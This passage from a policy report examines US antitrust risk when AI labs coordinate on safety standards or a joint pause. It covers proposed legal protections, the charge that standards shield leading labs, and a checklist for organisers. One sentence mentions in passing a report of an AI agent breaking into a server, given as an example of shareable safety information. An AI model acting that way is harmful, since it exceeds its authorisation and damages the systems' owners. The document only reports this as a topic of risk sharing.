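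On 23 February 2026 the DOJ and FTC asked the public what new guidance on collaboration between competitors should cover (*DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026)). They were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and no replacement guidelines seem to have appeared by early December. Companies have more guidance in Europe, where the European Commission revised its guidelines in 2023.

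American officials have sounded wary. In April the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted the country to be "a giant in the AI space", but also wanted to make sure companies followed the rules on sharing information and collaborating (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)). In September Amodei asked for an exemption that would let rivals coordinate a slowdown. Ferguson replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026)). He was giving his personal opinion, but a lab's lawyers should still take it seriously.

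The White House has encouraged Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards, but that gives them little legal protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not excuse price fixing by showing that government employees had known about it and quietly approved.

### Proposed legal protections

Some of the proposed protections need an act of Congress, while the agencies or the president could provide others now.

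| Protection | Does it need legislation? | Would it cover a joint pause? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New guidelines | No | They could explain how the agencies would judge one | Private plaintiffs can still sue |
| Advance review letter | No | Only if the Justice Department accepts the plan | The department can change its mind |
| Existing law on joint research | Only to extend it to pauses | Not at present | Members may still have to defend the project in court |
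| Exemption for sharing safety information | Yes | No | Rivals might use it as cover for commercial talks |
| Agreement under the Defense Production Act | No | Possibly | It needs the president's support and a link to national defence |
| Legal duty to pause | Yes, unless a regulator already has the power | Yes | Lawmakers must decide when a pause is necessary |

An alliance could ask for a review letter straight away. The members describe their plan, and the Justice Department replies that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suspects that labs have held back because a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed than before. Delay is another drawback in a fast-moving industry, although during the pandemic in 2020 the agencies aimed to answer urgent requests within seven days.

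The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects much joint research and testing. Courts must judge such projects under the rule of reason, and members that notify the antitrust agencies in advance can limit any damages to the actual loss. If a project cost customers $100 million, its members would owe $100 million instead of $300 million. The act excludes agreements that restrict what members sell, so it wouldn't cover a pause. Felstead suggests amending it to cover pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and go through a process that outsiders can review.

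The same act protects organisations that write standards, but only if their procedures are open and balanced and include an appeals process. This gives an alliance a legal reason, as well as a moral one, to treat outsiders fairly. The protection covers the organisation but not the companies that take part.

The usual template for protecting information sharing is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share details of cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would give the same protection to sharing information about risks from the most advanced AI models. A report on how an agent broke into a server might already qualify under the 2015 act, but a warning that a model gives good advice on growing viruses probably wouldn't. Congress let the act lapse for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, so a contract that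 relies on an exemption should specify what happens if it expires.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about coordinated slowdowns. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance or review letters. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another cited the engineers' case in doubting that agencies should weigh safety against competition at all. That objection is hard to overcome without legislation, because a pause offers customers safety by directly reducing competition.

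### The charge that standards protect the leading labs

Critics of the leading labs suspect that safety rules would mainly protect the companies that write them. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. A leading company gains if everyone slows down equally, even if its chief executive is sincere.

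The argument about standards has three premises. Compliance costs are largely fixed, so they burden small firms most. The founders decide which developers the standard covers. Customers or governments come to require the label, so nobody can do business without it.

Suppose meeting a standard costs $5 million a year. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a lab that brings in $10 billion, and 25 per cent for a firm that brings in $20 million. The small firm would probably have to raise its prices, find new investors or leave the market, even if its models were safe. It could ignore the standard only as long as its customers didn't ask for the label.

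Privacy regulation offers some evidence that rules can favour large firms. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites used about 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market for those suppliers became about 17 per cent more concentrated. Websites tended to drop the smaller suppliers. But much of the change had worn off by the end of 2018, and a privacy law differs in many ways from a private safety standard.

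Companies have also abused safety standards on purpose. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was about to allow plastic tubing for electrical wires in its model code, which many American states and cities turn into law. Makers of steel tubing argued that burning plastic might give off toxic fumes. That was a fair question to raise, but they tried to settle it by recruiting 230 people to join the association and vote against the change. The change failed by 394 votes to 390. The plastic tubing's maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the leading producer of steel tubing.

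### How far the charge fits the planned Standards Authority

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would let Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decide whom its rules cover. 李 reports that the authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Some people in the industry fear a new barrier to entry, particularly for open-model developers, who might struggle to help write the standards.

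Leaving those developers out of the first round of evaluations would spare them the cost for a while. They could still lose customers if buyers started asking for a certificate that these developers could not get. If their models later crossed the authority's threshold, they would have to follow rules their competitors had written.

Nobody has to use the authority's label yet, and its costs are unknown. But American brokers who deal with the public must by law belong to FINRA, the body the authority is modelled on. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. The planned authority would have no such supervisor. If a government later required the authority's certificate but did not supervise the authority, the labs would have a regulator's power over their rivals.

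The working group considered prominent outsiders for the leading posts, including former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not approached everyone on its list. An independent chief executive would help only if the founders couldn't dismiss her for a decision that went against them.

### Replies to the charge

One reply is to set thresholds by capability, so that expensive duties fall only on developers whose models could do serious harm. A firm that makes a tool for sorting invoices would be exempt. Thresholds based on size are simpler but less safe. California's 2025 law on advanced AI reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which would spare a small firm with a dangerous model that a capability threshold would cover. The founders could let outside scientists set the threshold and publish the tests behind it, so that the founders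 can't move it whenever a rival comes close.

Large members can also help small ones pay for outside testing. Suppose three labs with $10 billion each in revenue and ten firms with $20 million each all need $5 million of testing. If they split the $65 million total in proportion to revenue, each member pays roughly 0.2 per cent of its revenue, which is about $21.5 million for a lab and $43,000 for a small firm. A lab that wants its rivals to be careful should find this cheap, though it may object to subsidising competitors. Small firms would still have to spend their own staff's time on audits.

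Open rule-making, in which outsiders can comment on drafts, is the usual answer to the complaint that founders write the rules. The vote on plastic tubing shows that openness isn't enough, because a rich company can pack a meeting with its supporters. An alliance should limit each company to one vote and keep any one group, such as the leading labs, from holding a majority.

A safety certificate may even help small developers. Customers who can't judge a model's safety tend to choose a well-known developer, and a certificate gives an unknown firm another way to reassure them, provided the firm can afford one.

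Even a fair standard will keep some developers out, because it has to exclude careless ones to be useful. For each rule, an organiser can ask which accident it would prevent and whether a cheaper rule would prevent it just as well. They could easily justify requiring developers to test whether their models help with biological weapons, but probably not requiring them to use one of four expensive auditing firms for the test.

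### A checklist for the organiser

These precautions reduce the legal risk of setting standards and exchanging information, and they make exclusion harder to hide. They would do little to protect a private agreement to pause, so members should seek a law or a government order before making one.

1. **Publish the entry criteria.** State which risk each criterion addresses, and apply the same criteria to the founders.
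2. **Use a neutral host.** Nobody should rule on a competitor's product. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable because volunteers, one of them from a leading maker of boiler safety devices, had used its name to cast doubt on a smaller rival's device. The society was a non-profit and had gained nothing.
3. **Limit what members exchange.** Ban prices, customer details, launch dates and product plans. For statistics, the host could borrow from an old American rule for hospitals, under which a third party collected the data, waited three months and combined figures from at least five providers. Urgent safety warnings shouldn't wait, but they should contain only what the recipient needs to act.
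4. **Have a competition lawyer oversee meetings.** The lawyer approves the agenda, attends, keeps a record and stops any discussion that strays into business plans. The same limits apply at dinner afterwards.
5. **Give written reasons for a refusal.** Send them within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, and say what evidence would change the answer.
6. **Provide an appeal.** The independent people who hear it need the power to overturn the decision. The alliance should publish how many candidates it refuses and how many win on appeal, so that outsiders can see whether it treats small firms and close rivals differently from the rest.
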